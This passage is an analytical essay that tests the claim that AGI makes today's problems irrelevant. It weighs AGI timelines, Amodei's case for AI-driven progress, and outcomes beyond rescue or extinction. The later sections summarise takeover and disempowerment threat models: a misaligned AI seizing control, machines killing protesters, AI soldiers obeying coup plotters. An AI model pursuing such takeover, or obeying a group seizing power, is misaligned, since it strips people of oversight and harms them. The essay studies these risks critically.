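# Friendly and Unfriendly AGI: Whether a Misaligned AI Could Kill Everyone, and Whether Other Problems Would Still Matter

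## The two outcomes and the argument built on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can. The leading AI companies say they want to build one. People often argue that if they succeed, the AGI will either be on humanity's side and cure diseases, end poverty and repair the climate faster than people ever could, or it won't be and will kill everybody. On this view, today's work on those problems is unnecessary in the first case, and in the second nobody will be left to benefit from it, so a person who takes AGI seriously can stop worrying about malaria or pensions.

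Written out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI will arrive soon enough to matter.
2. Its arrival will end in one of two ways: the AGI is friendly, or it is misaligned.
3. If it is friendly, it solves today's problems.
4. If it is misaligned, it kills everyone.
5. Therefore today's problems do not matter.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. AGI might take fifty years, and most people who have today's problems would live with them until they died. There might be more than two outcomes, since an AI could leave people alive but powerless, or obey a murderous owner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues' *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats misuse and accidents as a path to extinction separate from misaligned goals. A friendly AI might know how to cure a disease but still have to wait years for a clinical trial, and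 no amount of intelligence can resolve some conflicts, such as a border dispute. A misaligned AI might have no reason to kill everyone, or no way to do it.

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that today's problems will end at some point after AGI arrives, either because the AGI solved them or because the people who had them are dead. To conclude that those problems don't matter now, a person has to assume that what happens in the meantime doesn't count. Suppose a patient will have an operation next spring that will either cure her or kill her. Her doctor should still give her painkillers tonight, even though her pain will be gone by summer either way.

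The conclusion also assumes that work on today's problems doesn't change the odds of the two outcomes. This may be false. A government that handles ordinary business well is probably better able to regulate AI well, and two countries at war are less likely to agree on limits to it.

Critics of the subject often make roughly the reverse argument, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and point out that more money and attention for AI could go to both present harms and future risks. A similar reply applies to the claim that AGI makes everything else irrelevant, because caring about one problem doesn't by itself make another smaller.

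### What the words mean

An AGI that only just meets the definition would not be enough to bring about either outcome. One system with the abilities of one good scientist will neither cure every disease nor defeat eight billion people. Most people who picture rescue or extinction are imagining superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The argument therefore depends on an unstated step from AGI to superintelligence, or at least to so many AGIs working so fast that the difference no longer matters.

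The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about this danger for longer than almost anyone, expects that step to be quick. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives several reasons. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Computing power can often be added to an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. And in the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go is a favourable example, because the rules settle who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Many of the skills a superintelligence would need, such as judging which line of research is worth starting, have no such clear measure of success.

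People often use "singularity" to refer to this whole subject. In the narrower sense, it is a period of very fast change that some people expect once machines can improve machines. A better AI would design a still better one, and each round might be faster than the last. Someone who firmly believes in a singularity can expect it to end well, badly, or in some other way.

Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and actions good for people, and an aligned AI is one where that work has succeeded. "Friendly AI" is the older term for an aligned AI. The term is slightly misleading because friendliness usually refers to manner. A warm, patient chatbot may be pursuing something its users would hate, and an AI may be friendly in the sense used here even if it is curt and refuses half of what people ask. Pleasant conversation is therefore weak evidence about an AI's goals, particularly when a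 company has trained it to converse pleasantly.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests, though it need not be hostile. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the problem with King Midas, an example they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and found that he couldn't eat. Nobody in the story wished him harm, but what he asked for differed from what he wanted.

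Human extinction means that no living human remains. A disaster that killed 999 of every 1,000 people would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but it would not be extinction, because more than eight million of the world's 8.3 billion people would survive. Writers also speak of existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. The philosopher Toby Ord and others use "existential risk" in this wider sense, while Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep it for the risk of extinction, since most of the public argument is about that. The difference matters for the fourth premise, which is only about everyone dying.

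### Where the pairing of hope and doom comes from

The two outcomes have appeared together from the start. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers have worried mostly about whether that condition would be met.

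Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named physical human extinction as one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening, and asked readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. The comparison undermines a simple choice between rescue and death, because farm animals are neither rescued nor extinct.

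Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called MIRI, introduced the term "friendly" AI. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a long technical proposal based on the hopeful premise that engineers could design an AI's goals so that it would benefit people and continue to do so as it grew more capable. The phrase "benevolent goal architectures" in the subtitle makes it fairly clear that Yudkowsky was referring to the AI's goals rather than its manner. He later explained that he capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

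Yudkowsky gave that explanation in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", where he treated AI both as a danger and as a possible means of dealing with other dangers. He also gave a warning there that applies to both halves of the argument. Some people reason that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it. Others reason that it could invent medicines that save millions of lives, so somebody should. Yudkowsky pointed out that both groups fail to show that the AI would choose to do what it could do. A superintelligence could also build enormous cheesecakes, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, so he called this mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy.

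He became much more pessimistic after that. On April 1, 2022, he published a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that training cannot reliably determine such a system's goals.

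This is the best-known defence of something like the fourth premise, but it is narrower than the premise. It concerns only superintelligence, not every misaligned AI, and it is conditional on somebody building one. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to prevent that, so they plainly think people can still affect the outcome. In the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Kraus mainly objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what the world will do before a superhuman system exists. The last question is easy to overlook because the common argument skips from today to the ending and leaves out the decisions people will make in between.

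### How near AGI is

The most widely cited measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. A model with a ten-hour horizon can do about half of the jobs that take a skilled person ten hours. In METR's original results, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.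 The individual figures are rough. In Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a METR researcher explained that the estimate of about 12 hours for one model early in 2026 had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon started at 12 hours and doubled every four months, models would reach tasks of a full working month, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2027.

Some people who work closely on AI now expect AGI within a few years. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

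People who run AI companies have recently forecast AI progress more accurately than their critics, which is a reason not to discount their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

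Progress is less even on work that can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its own capabilities index, on tasks from its staff's actual work, and none met its standard for an employee. AGI as defined above must also be able to do this kind of work. A forecast of AGI within a few years therefore depends on models catching up in these weak areas. They may well do so, but the time-horizon trend alone isn't enough to show that they will.

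A different objection accepts that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly but denies that the world will change as fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They still want people to redesign slow institutions and make society better able to absorb shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against both utopian and dystopian visions of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025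 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

If they are right, AGI could arrive in 2028 and leave most of today's problems in place for years afterwards, so "soon enough to matter" would have to refer to when its effects arrive rather than when AGI is built. The delay would probably differ between the two outcomes. Trials, permits and professional habits slow down an AI that works through hospitals and governments. An AI that acted without permission would still face physical obstacles, but it would not wait for regulators. This view therefore gives more reason to doubt a quick rescue than to doubt a quick disaster.

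## What a good outcome would solve

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei makes the most detailed case for the third premise, that a friendly AI would solve today's problems. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial reason to be hopeful, but he has also worked as a biologist and expects many delays. He assumes that powerful AI arrives and everything goes right, then asks what could change in the following five to ten years.

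Amodei has in mind an AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and able to operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data and society set the pace. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer scientist. Amodei wants people to ask, for each task, how much being smarter helps and how soon.

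Amodei names several limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed. Data may be missing or too noisy to settle a question. Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead with any amount of computing power. If small errors in a forecast double every day, for instance, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Laws, habits and bureaucracy also slow things down, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these obstacles eventually, for example by developing lab-dish tests to replace experiments on live animals.

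### Fifty years of biology in five

Amodei's central estimate is that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei predicts prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and the end of most cancers.

The estimate starts from the observation that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and many came from small, poorly funded projects. Most don't depend on each other, so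 an AI could pursue hundreds at once.

The figures are consistent, since ten times the normal rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years' worth of progress. But the tenfold rate is a guess about major discoveries, while the 50-to-100-year estimate covers all of biology and medicine. If those discoveries account for half of progress and only they speed up, ten years would bring 55 years' worth, with 50 from the discoveries and 5 from everything else. Amodei argues that everything else mostly follows from the discoveries. That may be true of laboratory science, but giving patients new drugs also requires trained nurses, and discovering a drug doesn't provide that training.

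Two of his historical examples are also less clear than they look. He writes that people had known about CRISPR since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing. Researchers first noticed the odd DNA sequences in 1987, but they showed only in 2007 that bacteria use them as an immune system. Gene editing began in 2012, about five years after people learned what CRISPR did. He also says that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. That is roughly the time from the first human trial, in March 2020, to emergency authorisation that December. Full approval in the United States came in August 2021.

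His point about trials is stronger. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. To detect a difference between two groups of patients, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the size of the effect measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 people per group, while a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. Better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials to show that they work, but checking for rare or delayed side effects would take as many people and as much time as before. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people, however well the drug works. Detecting harm that appears after five years also takes at least five years.

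Some people think Amodei is too cautious because he mostly imagines AIs somewhat better than the best human scientists, and a superintelligence would be far better than that. It could apply more thought to one obstacle than humanity has ever applied to anything, and it could direct robots that run experiments day and night. Amodei replies that AI probably will build better AI, but that each addition of intelligence will help less once something else limits progress. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The average rate is about the same, but he thinks some rounds of trial and error have to happen one after another, and one year is too short for them.

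### Knowledge, resources and agreement

Biology is a favourable case because knowledge is often the main thing missing. Other problems persist even though people know how to solve them, because the solution takes resources and organisation or because people won't agree to it.

Dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, is mostly a problem of knowledge. No drug restores the lost sight. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes how Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit lab FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment. Robin read the literature, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, work that would usually take a research team weeks or months. Doctors still have to find out whether the candidate works in people, and a trial has to follow patients for a long time because the disease damages the eye slowly. But if it works, the knowledge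 is available to everyone and free to copy, so one discovery can help every patient in the world.

Clean water is different because engineers have known for more than a century how to filter water, chlorinate it and keep sewage out of it, yet roughly two billion people still lack a safe supply at home. Their towns need pipes, pumps, spare parts, electricity and someone paid to maintain them. An AI could design cheaper pumps, work out where to drill and predict which pipe will burst next, but each village would still need its own pipe. Even a cheap remedy can take a long time to reach everyone. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of the disease occurred in 1977.

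Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease because many existing health measures haven't reached everyone who needs them, and because corruption and poverty make each other worse. He gives annual output per person as about $2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 10 percent growth a year, roughly China's rate during its long boom, it would take 38 years to get from the first figure to the second. Doing it in ten years would require growth of about 44 percent a year. Robots that build other robots might make that possible, but better economic advice to governments would not.

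Countries that fail to agree can end up at war even when a peaceful deal would be better for both. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 units to each. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. The stronger country can then expect 50 units from a war and the weaker one 30, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70. The political scientist James Fearon used reasoning like this in 1995 to ask why wars happen. One of his answers was that governments bluff about their strength, so they can't agree on the odds. Another was that a country may refuse a fair deal because it expects a stronger neighbour to break it later. He also noted that some disputed things, such as a holy site, are hard to divide.

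A superintelligence could help settle some conflicts, since many last only because nobody has found a compromise or trusts the person proposing it. It could estimate the odds of victory better than generals do, or hear each government's secrets in confidence and propose a division that both would accept. It could also watch a border for violations around the clock. Amodei suggests using AI within a country to gather citizens' opinions and look for common ground, and mentions early work by the Computational Democracy Project, some of it with Anthropic.

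But both countries would have AI. An AI that is good at detecting bluffs is probably also good at bluffing, and better weapons might persuade a government that it can win. An AI could guarantee that neither side breaks a treaty only if both sides first agreed to give it the power to punish them. Conflict also differs from disease because an opponent can use AI too. Amodei writes that he sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace and democracy in the way he expects it to favour health.

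The distribution of wealth is harder still, because part of the disagreement is a conflict of interests rather than a mistake. For any given total, more for one person means less for another, and no discovery changes that. An AI can make the total much larger, and people may quarrel less when everyone has plenty. But it could also create a new dispute over how people get an income. Amodei expects that AI will eventually do nearly all work so cheaply that the present economy "will no longer make sense". He doesn't know how people would get an income then, and he suspects a universal basic income is only a small part of the answer.

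Most problems are partly scientific and partly practical or political. Better batteries would help with climate change, but somebody has to build the power stations and governments have to agree on who pays. A friendly AI might therefore solve the scientific part of a problem in a year, while the rest might still take decades.

### What AI solved in 2026

The results of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. Some of the most impressive came in mathematics, where an answer needs no laboratory. On October 26, OpenAI announced three discoveries by its models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Another discovery was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed lower limit on the time needed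 to solve certain logic problems, is false. The last concerned whether the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together can be given an exact mathematical form.

Checking was also quick. OpenAI had the local smoothing proof on October 18 and a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. Even so, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Hundreds of papers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and researchers now have to work out which tasks computers could do faster. The report says turning the result into practical algorithms will take much more research.

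A result in medicine is closer to everyday needs. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science*, of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each further test against its cost. Microsoft tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor would, and it reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of them. Physicians were right in 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with them. On emergency-department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

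The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. The physicians were generalists, and in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) attributes this objection to the technology site TechCrunch. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston. Still, the result shows how knowledge can sometimes substitute for a scarce resource. A town with no specialist can't train one in a week, but it could use a program like this if it has an internet connection and a clinic that can carry out the tests, though it would still need the medicines.

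The broadest evidence about ordinary science comes from *AI in Science*, a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, examined more than 2,600 specialised AI models and surveyed over 600 scientists (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. They also reported that work now gets stuck later, at physical experiments and checking.

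Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages in the past two years, and 41 percent said they had more untested hypotheses than before. Among those who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels. There is still good reason to believe the general finding, because testing a prediction about a protein requires making the protein and trying it in a living system, whereas a proof can be checked using formal rules. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual labs, told Hall that physical automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments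 and becomes much harder with animals.

If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace. To do better, it has to reduce the number of experiments or make them faster. One way, which *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) discusses, is to choose tests by how much uncertainty they would remove, as well as by cost and plausibility. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and one of them is right. If an AI chose the ideas well enough that ten were right, the laboratory would make ten discoveries a year instead of one. Discovery would speed up even if each experiment took as long as before, which supports Amodei's optimism more than the survey does.

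Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But people who have signed up for such a plan are likely to think well of it. Also, over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, not experiments.

### Accepting harm now for solutions later

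One argument for burning more gas today is that it could help build a friendly AI sooner, which would then solve climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in 2024 for committing fully to data centres because the world would miss its climate goals anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argues against this approach.

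The chapter argues that there are different kinds of intelligence, rather than a single scale on which more is always better. Bats and chimpanzees, for example, are clever in different ways, each suited to its own life. A machine that was best at everything might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might finish too late to help. A more limited machine is more likely, and it might lack the abilities needed to solve a problem like poverty. Such problems are also hard because they involve many people who act in their own short-term interest. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution. The harm from faster construction is already known, and the chapter concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

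Part of this argument is out of date. The chapter doubts that skill with language can turn into scientific creativity, and says there is no reason to be confident that superintelligence is possible. But a model of broadly the kind it doubted produced the proof of local smoothing, which depended on a newly constructed equation. It no longer seems safe to say that the benefits will "almost certainly" come too late for anyone. The chapter also exaggerates when it suggests that the attempt itself could end humanity through climate change. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. That share is growing, but it is far too small to determine whether humanity survives.

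The point about coordination holds up much better, since none of the 2026 results required rival groups to agree on anything. The chapter's objection to the bet itself also holds, and would even if superintelligence were certain. In that case, Schmidt's extra data centres could only make solutions arrive sooner. If they bring a solution forward from 2036 to 2035, the gain is one extra year with it, and the added pollution should be weighed against that year, not against never having the solution. A year could still be worth a great deal, for instance if it saved millions of patients, but the comparison has to be made for each problem. For a problem that waits mainly on a treaty, the gain may be close to nothing. The people who suffer from the pollution may also not be the ones who benefit.

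### Whose wishes a friendly AI would serve

So far "friendly" has meant good for people, but people don't always want the same things. Although nearly everyone wants a cure for cancer, far fewer agree about abortion, the place of religion in law or which country should own Kashmir. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* lists several related difficulties, including which human values an AI should follow, what it should do when they conflict, and the fact that people's present values are imperfect.

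Taking a vote doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose three citizens are deciding what to do with a budget surplus. Ann ranks hospitals first, roads second and tax cuts third. Ben ranks roads first, tax cuts second and hospitals third. Carl ranks tax cuts first, hospitals second and roads third. Two of the three prefer hospitals to roads, two prefer roads to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the AI chooses, a majority prefers another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and greater intelligence doesn't remove it, because nobody has made an error.

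An AI could instead obey its owner, which avoids the paradox but might let a few people rule everyone else. It could follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, though they might still disagree. Or it could leave most decisions to people, in which case many of today's disputes would continue even with a friendly AI.

Amodei's proposal for peace is that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. If this went well, the result could be what he calls an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. Many people would be glad to live in that world, but the Chinese government would probably not call the AI that brought it about friendly.

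## Outcomes that are neither rescue nor extinction

The second premise allows only two outcomes, a friendly AI and a misaligned one. An AI that keeps one alliance permanently ahead of its rivals fits neither description well, and experts don't agree that there are only two possibilities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert views into three groups. The first predicts that whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first will be able to neutralise every opponent's defences easily. The second, the only one that includes extinction, predicts that people will lose control of superintelligence and end up either extinct or permanently powerless. The third predicts that AI will do a large share of today's work without remaking or ending civilisation.

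The least dramatic alternative is that AGI arrives and people stay in charge. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) draw a decision tree for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. The first branches are whether such an AI arrives and, if so, whether it takes over the main decisions. If it does, the next are whether its goals match human flourishing and, if they match at first, whether they stay open to correction. Without a takeover, they expect faster growth than today but no explosion, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. Many of today's problems would then shrink gradually, much as they have in other periods of growth.

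One of their illustrations gives each branch a 50 percent chance of going either way. If the AI arrives, there is a 50 percent chance that it never takes over, a 12.5 percent chance of lasting abundance, and a 37.5 percent chance of what they call doom, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. These odds are not a forecast, but under them the most likely outcome is that the AI never takes over, which an argument that allows only rescue and extinction leaves out.

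### Three endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often conflate. Human extinction has the strict sense given earlier and applies to the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Irreversible collapse of civilisation means that people have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, although some may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it, even if everyone is healthy and rich.

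These outcomes can overlap. If a few thousand people survived on scraps in a world controlled by machines, humanity would have suffered both collapse and disempowerment. But none of the three implies another, so evidence that AI could wreck the world economy doesn't show that it could kill everyone, including people on remote islands.

A disaster's severity is also different from its permanence. Suppose a disaster killed 99 percent of people and left 83 million. If the survivors kept enough knowledge and farmland for their numbers to grow by 1 percent a year, the population would return to 8.3 billion in about 460 years. That would be by far the worst event in history, but not an irreversible collapse. A much milder disaster could be irreversible if it destroyed something later generations could not replace. In either case, the survivors would still have most of today's problems and fewer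 means of dealing with them. They would still catch malaria, for instance, but the factories that make the drugs for it might have closed.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even without a machine rebellion, people could gradually lose control of their economies, cultures and governments. These systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they depend on human labor, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

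Labour receives about 60 percent of output in the United States, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so firms mostly sell to people who earn money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, those people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make what they need. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that needs soldiers has to avoid orders that most soldiers would refuse. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI police loses both reasons. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Ideologies that killed off their believers have tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AIs spread among themselves might survive even if it killed people.

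Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country with slow human commanders may lose a war. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to be poor, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

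Which of today's problems remained would depend on how far people were disempowered. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct all 100 units of an economy's output today. If output grows to 2,000 units and AI systems direct 90 percent of it, people direct 200 units, twice as much as before but only a tenth of the total. Disease and poverty might largely disappear in such a world, but bad government would remain, as would pollution from industries that people could no longer regulate. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while food and housing became unaffordable, so hunger and homelessness would get worse even as the economy boomed. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

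People would have some warning, so the process might not run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies a shared assumption that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Workers who had lost their wages would still have votes for a while, and they could also strike or riot. Governments with other income don't always neglect their citizens. Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil income, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and it still needs Norwegians to work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate, because the companies that gained from automation would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They make a good case that people would lose a protection they have always had, but it is less clear that people would fail to build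 another while they still could.

### Deaths that nobody intended

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how a similar process could end in omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people. They classify scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. Unintentional omnicide is first on their list, and a scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest. An attack on one country that spreads to the whole world counts as intentional, as it would in the law of murder.

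Critch and Tsimerman tell a story for each category. In the story about states, governments program drones to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war. In the story about institutions, many robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine. In the third story, small groups who want humanity gone rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. Only the story about AI resembles the usual picture of a misaligned AI that kills everyone. In it, a system that runs a social media service acquires a more general AI, wins a war with the help of human allies, and keeps the survivors entertained until the machine economy no longer needs them.

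In the unintentional story, language models first take over business correspondence because they are smarter and more patient than office staff. Humanoid robots then become common as assistants, and many owners come to see them as friends. People argue about whether the robots are conscious, and more and more places grant them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow AI systems' advice, the economy improves, and some countries let AIs hold office. Unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity. Soon robots do most of the producing and consuming, and people are a minority of voters.

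After that, landowners in one region after another find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure pay better than crops. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. Machines kill the violent protesters "as pests", and most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world gives up agriculture.

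This famine could happen even if every machine were aligned. Critch and Tsimerman's story doesn't establish that, because they never say that the robots are aligned, and a machine that kills protesters as pests obviously isn't friendly. But those killings don't cause the famine. Suppose instead that every AI does exactly what its owner wants, and that one hectare can either feed ten people or carry solar panels. If the ten people can pay $3,000 a year between them and a data centre will pay $5,000, an AI that manages the land for profit will recommend panels. Food prices rise as farmland disappears, which brings some land back into farming, but only as far as hungry people can pay, so people still starve. Ireland went on exporting food during the famine of the 1840s for much the same reason.

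An AI that serves its owner faithfully is not necessarily good for people in general, which is the sense of "friendly" that the common argument requires. Even an AI that cared about everyone might achieve little by itself, since a rival firm could buy the land that the AI refused to build on. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its instructions correctly.

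As a forecast, the farmland story is doubtful in two places. Governments would have to give votes and property to enormous numbers of machines, and they could refuse. The robots' charity is also hard to reconcile with the famine. Feeding 8.3 billion people at two dollars a day would cost about $6 trillion a year, or roughly 5 percent of the world's present output. In an economy ten times as large, it would be half a percent, unless food had become much more expensive. For the famine to happen, robots that had promised their earnings to charity would have to spend almost none of that money on feeding people.

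### People who seize power with AI

A small group could take power much faster by using AI that obeys it, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has so far required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, a coup attempt by hardliners in the Soviet government collapsed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that AI soldiers loyal to the plotters would have obeyed.

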